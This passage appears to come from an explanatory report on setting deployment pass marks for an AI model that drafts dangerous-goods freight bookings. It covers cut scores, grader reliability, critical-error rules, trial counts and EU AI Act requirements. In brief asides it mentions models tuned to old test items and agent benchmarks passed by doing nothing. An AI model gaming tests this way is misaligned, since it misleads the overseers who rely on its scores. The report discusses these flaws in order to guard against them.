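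A freight company could do the same with draft bookings. Suppose acceptable and unacceptable drafts are equally common and average 80 and 60 points on a checklist, respectively, both with a standard deviation of 8. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the curves cross at 70, and about 11% of the unacceptable drafts score above 70.

If letting a bad draft through is ten times worse than rejecting a good one, the cut score should move up to where good drafts are ten times as common as bad ones:

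70 + (8²/20) × ln 10 ≈ 77.4

where the 20 is the gap between the two averages. Only about 1.5% of the bad drafts would then get through, but the company would reject 37% of the good ones.

This cut score applies to a single draft. Before approving a model, the company must also decide what share of the model's drafts must reach it, which can't be determined by sorting drafts.

The pass mark also depends on the method used to set it. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* compared the Angoff, borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods on the same rating scale, for a procedure that gives newborns a substance to help them breathe, and the pass marks ranged from 63.4% to 70.6%. Specialists can also miss errors in work they are examining, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues found with scientists, and they can't judge failures that don't appear in the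 sample.

Reading outputs is slow. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team asked teaching experts to rate whole conversations, but the task was so tedious that the developers took it over. If a freight company's developers took over the rating in the same way, the company would lose the knowledge it had recruited the specialists for.

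Automated graders are faster but can be unreliable near a cut score. *LLM Judges as Raters* applied a cut score of 600 points to a set of exam essays. With the harshest of the cheaper models as grader, 56% of all the essays failed despite having passing reference scores. Calibrating the grader on 100 essays reduced that to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite having failing reference scores, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

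In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes that when graders' scores decide whether a company deploys a system, their agreement should be at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic is 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Caban also warns that graders can agree perfectly about a distorted test, so a high alpha is only a first check.

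### Finding failures before the panel meets

A small team can spend a few weeks trying to make the model fail on realistic files, then write a test item for each kind of failure it finds. People who know the model can also join the panel and describe failures they have seen. This is the most direct way to cover failures that freight specialists would never think to test for, such as an invented permit number.

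The closest evidence comes from the same chatbot team, which first drafted marking criteria from online advice on teaching but found them too generic. The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts revised the criteria, compared real chatbot answers with an automated grader's scores, and tried the chatbot.

Seeing real answers helped the experts notice where the grader disagreed with them, and they clarified some of the wording. But they made only small changes at this stage, partly because they could not immediately see how an edit would affect the scores. Trying the chatbot led to no major changes either. Szymanski and colleagues also report that the experts' limited knowledge of AI made it hard for them to design criteria. So a demonstration on the morning of the panel meeting would probably not be enough.

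New items can also be flawed. Caban cites a study of ten popular tests for AI agents, which found that a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because leaving the booking alone was the right result. Similarly, if a freight item gives credit for leaving the permit field blank, a model that always leaves it blank would pass. The organisers could pair each incomplete file with a complete one and give credit only if the model handles both correctly.

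Even a long search can miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in one file out of 500, the chance that it appears in none of *n* randomly chosen files is (499/500)ⁿ, which is 37% for 500 files and 5% for 1,500. People who deliberately look for weak points should do better than random sampling, but it is hard to say by how much.

Adding AI specialists to the panel has drawbacks too. The doctoral students in Park and colleagues' pilot were only slightly better than a constant guess at forecasting models' test scores, so specialists may be more useful for describing failures than for estimating probabilities. Those who work for the model's supplier also have an interest in a low threshold. The organisers could let specialists advise the judges without giving ratings.

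Adding items achieves little if a single total score decides whether the model passes. If the team adds five items on missing permits to a 100-item exam, a model that gets all five wrong loses less than 5% of the marks.

### Separate minimums and critical errors

The panel can instead set a minimum score for each part of the exam and list errors that fail the candidate outright. Dangerous-goods specialists can do this without knowing how models fail, because putting two incompatible chemicals in one container is unacceptable whether a person or a model does it.

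Some licensing exams for people already use this kind of rule. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, analysed a year of practical exams for US dentists, taken by 284 candidates. Candidates lost points for minor errors but failed automatically if they made a "domain critical error", such as drilling so deep that the patient needs a crown instead of a filling.

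In the three exams that had both kinds of error, candidates failed 31 of 711 procedures.

| Reason for failing | Procedures |
|---|---|
| Critical error only | 22 |
| Too many minor errors only | 4 |
| Both | 5 |

The 22 candidates' attempts in the first row would all have passed on an ordinary total score. Minor errors also correlated only weakly with critical ones (0.38 overall and 0.06 for one type of filling), so raising the pass mark would have been a poor substitute for the rule. The study did not follow candidates into practice, so it did not test whether the rule protected patients.

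Examiners often disagreed about whether a critical error had happened. Three of them marked each piece of work independently, and an error counted only if at least two had recorded it. Of the 280 possible critical errors they recorded, only 111 (40%) counted. This rule protects people from losing a licence because of one examiner's mistake. A company doesn't have to give a model that protection, so it could have another specialist investigate every critical error that anyone reports.

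Davis-Becker and Buckendahl warn that subject experts may insist on automatic failure for errors in very small parts of their field. If a logistics panel did this, its list of critical errors could grow until no model or planner would pass. A milder option, which they report from the US medical licensing exam, is to deduct points for dangerous choices.

Automatic failure also becomes stricter as the exam gets longer. A model that makes a critical error in 0.5% of the cases where one is possible has a 5% chance of failing an exam with ten such cases, 39% with 100 and 92% with 500. A company that tests more thoroughly would therefore reject more models at the same level of risk, unless the panel sets an acceptable rate of critical errors.

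Setting a separate minimum for each part of an exam can also reject good models by chance. If an exam has six parts of 20 items each and requires 18 correct (90%) in each part, a model with a long-run accuracy of 95% in every part would still fail at least one part about 38% of the time. With 200 items per part and a minimum of 180, it would almost always pass. A model can answer all 1,200 items in hours, although that many would exhaust a human candidate.

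### A maximum rate for severe errors

A panel can say how often a severe error is tolerable and leave the company to test whether the model stays below that rate. Suppose the limit is 1%. If the model's true rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no severe errors in *n* independent trials would be at most 0.99ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

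0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 trials without a single severe error. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995.

This test does not require anyone to predict which errors the model will make, but a good model will fail if it makes one unlucky error. The company can allow an error or two if it runs more trials. The last column shows how often a model with a true error rate of 0.2%, well within the limit, would pass.

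| Severe errors allowed | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a 0.2% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The company must choose a row before it starts testing, and it can't keep testing new versions until one passes. If it tests ten versions that each have a true error rate of exactly 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one completes 299 trials without an error.

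The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and drawn from real use. Running the same 30 orders ten times each gives 300 trials, but if the model always handles a given order the same way, they provide only as much information as 30 trials and show only that the rate is below about 10%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a similar problem in testing skin-cancer software, where several images may come from one patient, and suggest that splitting the data by patient may be better than splitting it by image. For freight, drawing orders at random from the whole year is much safer than taking them all from one customer.

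Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for real ones. Caban describes an experiment on retail tasks in which an AI agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately hard tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones.

The panel also has to say what the 1% is a percentage of. If only one order in 100 includes goods that must travel apart, 299 random orders will contain about three. A model that got half of those wrong would make a severe error on 0.5% of all orders, and would have a 22% chance of making none in the 299 trials. If the panel cares about segregating these goods, the trials should come from orders that include them. The company would need to search about 30,000 past orders to find 299 of these, so a small company might have to pool its records with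 other companies.

A model with a severe-error rate just below 1% could pass the test and still make almost 100 severe errors in 10,000 relevant orders. If the people checking the trials miss 20% of severe errors, 299 apparently clean trials show only that the true rate is below about 1.25%.

### When to repeat the exercise

A deployment threshold can go out of date when the model or the work changes. The two changes need different responses, because a new model version does not change what safe freight work requires.

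| What has changed | What to test again | What to ask the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | The whole exam and the severe-error trials | Nothing, unless new failures appear |
| Tools, such as web search | The same, with the new tools | Whether new items or critical errors are needed |
| Rules for dangerous goods | Everything the new rules affect | Ratings for new items and a review of the critical errors |
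| The model's job, such as booking without approval | Everything | New requirements |

This division works if the judges rated what the work requires. If they instead estimated how a barely acceptable model would perform, a new generation of models might change their idea of such a model, and they would have to redo their estimates.

Retesting shows how a model performs after each supplier update, but there is little evidence on how often a panel needs to meet again. *LLM Judges as Raters* gives the closest figures, which are for recalibrating automated graders. After a version change that would have shifted scores by 133 points, recalibration left an error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. That suggests companies can keep a grader's scale steady with fairly few resources.

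Keeping a panel's standard steady is harder. New judges may be stricter or more lenient than the old ones, and judges who meet after every release may gradually lower the standard to suit the available models. The organisers could have each new panel rate 30 of the old items without seeing the earlier ratings. If the average for those items falls by five points under the same rules, the judges have become more lenient.

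### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act gives no number for the "appropriate" accuracy it requires of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page adds only that the level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Its *Article 9* page requires regular reviews of the system's risks, and testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before the system goes into use.

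These requirements do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A dangerous-goods assistant may not count as high-risk. The Act's list covers safety components in the operation of infrastructure such as road traffic and energy supply. In the European Commission's draft examples, a system that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges is covered, but one that only warns power-grid staff, who then decide what to do, is not. None of the examples resembles an assistant that drafts freight bookings.

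For a system that does count, a documented panel could set a threshold before testing and explain why it chose that threshold and why it treats some errors as worse than others. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document these considerations. They expect the official technical standard on accuracy to describe procedures and leave the choice of threshold largely to providers.

A provider could not use the panel's report to show that the test orders resemble real ones or that the system keeps meeting the threshold after release. The report also would not give the provider a legal presumption that the system complies with the Act. Providers get that presumption only by following harmonised standards. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

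### An illustrative procedure for a dangerous-goods assistant

The following illustrative procedure combines the repairs. It is not an established protocol, and its figures are invented, except for the trial numbers calculated above. The assistant drafts container bookings from customers' orders, and a planner approves each draft.

1. **Look for failures.** Two dangerous-goods specialists and two people who know the model spend three weeks trying to make it fail on past orders. They find that it sometimes invents permit numbers, and write pairs of items with and without a permit in the file.
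2. **Name the critical errors.** A panel of ten dangerous-goods specialists lists three: incompatible goods in one container, a wrong hazard class and an invented permit number.
3. **Set the minimums.** The judges privately rate how often the assistant ought to get each remaining item right, discuss their ratings and rate again. The averages give minimums of 92% for documents and 96% for stowage. The organisers record these before showing any model's results.
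4. **Show the data.** The judges see item results from four unnamed models. They may remove faulty items, but must give a written reason to do with the work if they lower a rating.
5. **Check against real drafts.** Specialists sort 200 of the models' drafts into acceptable and unacceptable without seeing their scores. If models that reach the minimums often produce unacceptable drafts, the panel revises the items or the minimums.
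6. **Run the final test.** The assistant answers 300 new items on each part. It also drafts bookings for 473 orders, drawn at random from all of last year's orders with goods that must travel apart. It may make a critical error on no more than one of them. Two specialists check each draft, and a third investigates any critical error that either of them reports.
7. **Decide.** Suppose the assistant scores 95% on documents and 97% on stowage but makes critical errors on three orders. It fails, even though it beat both minimums. After the supplier fixes the fault, the company draws 473 different orders, because the supplier may have tuned the model to the old ones.
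8. **Supervise and retest.** If the new version passes, planners continue to check every draft and record the errors they find. The company repeats the final test whenever the model or its tools change, and recalls the panel when the rules for dangerous goods change or the company wants to let the assistant book without approval.
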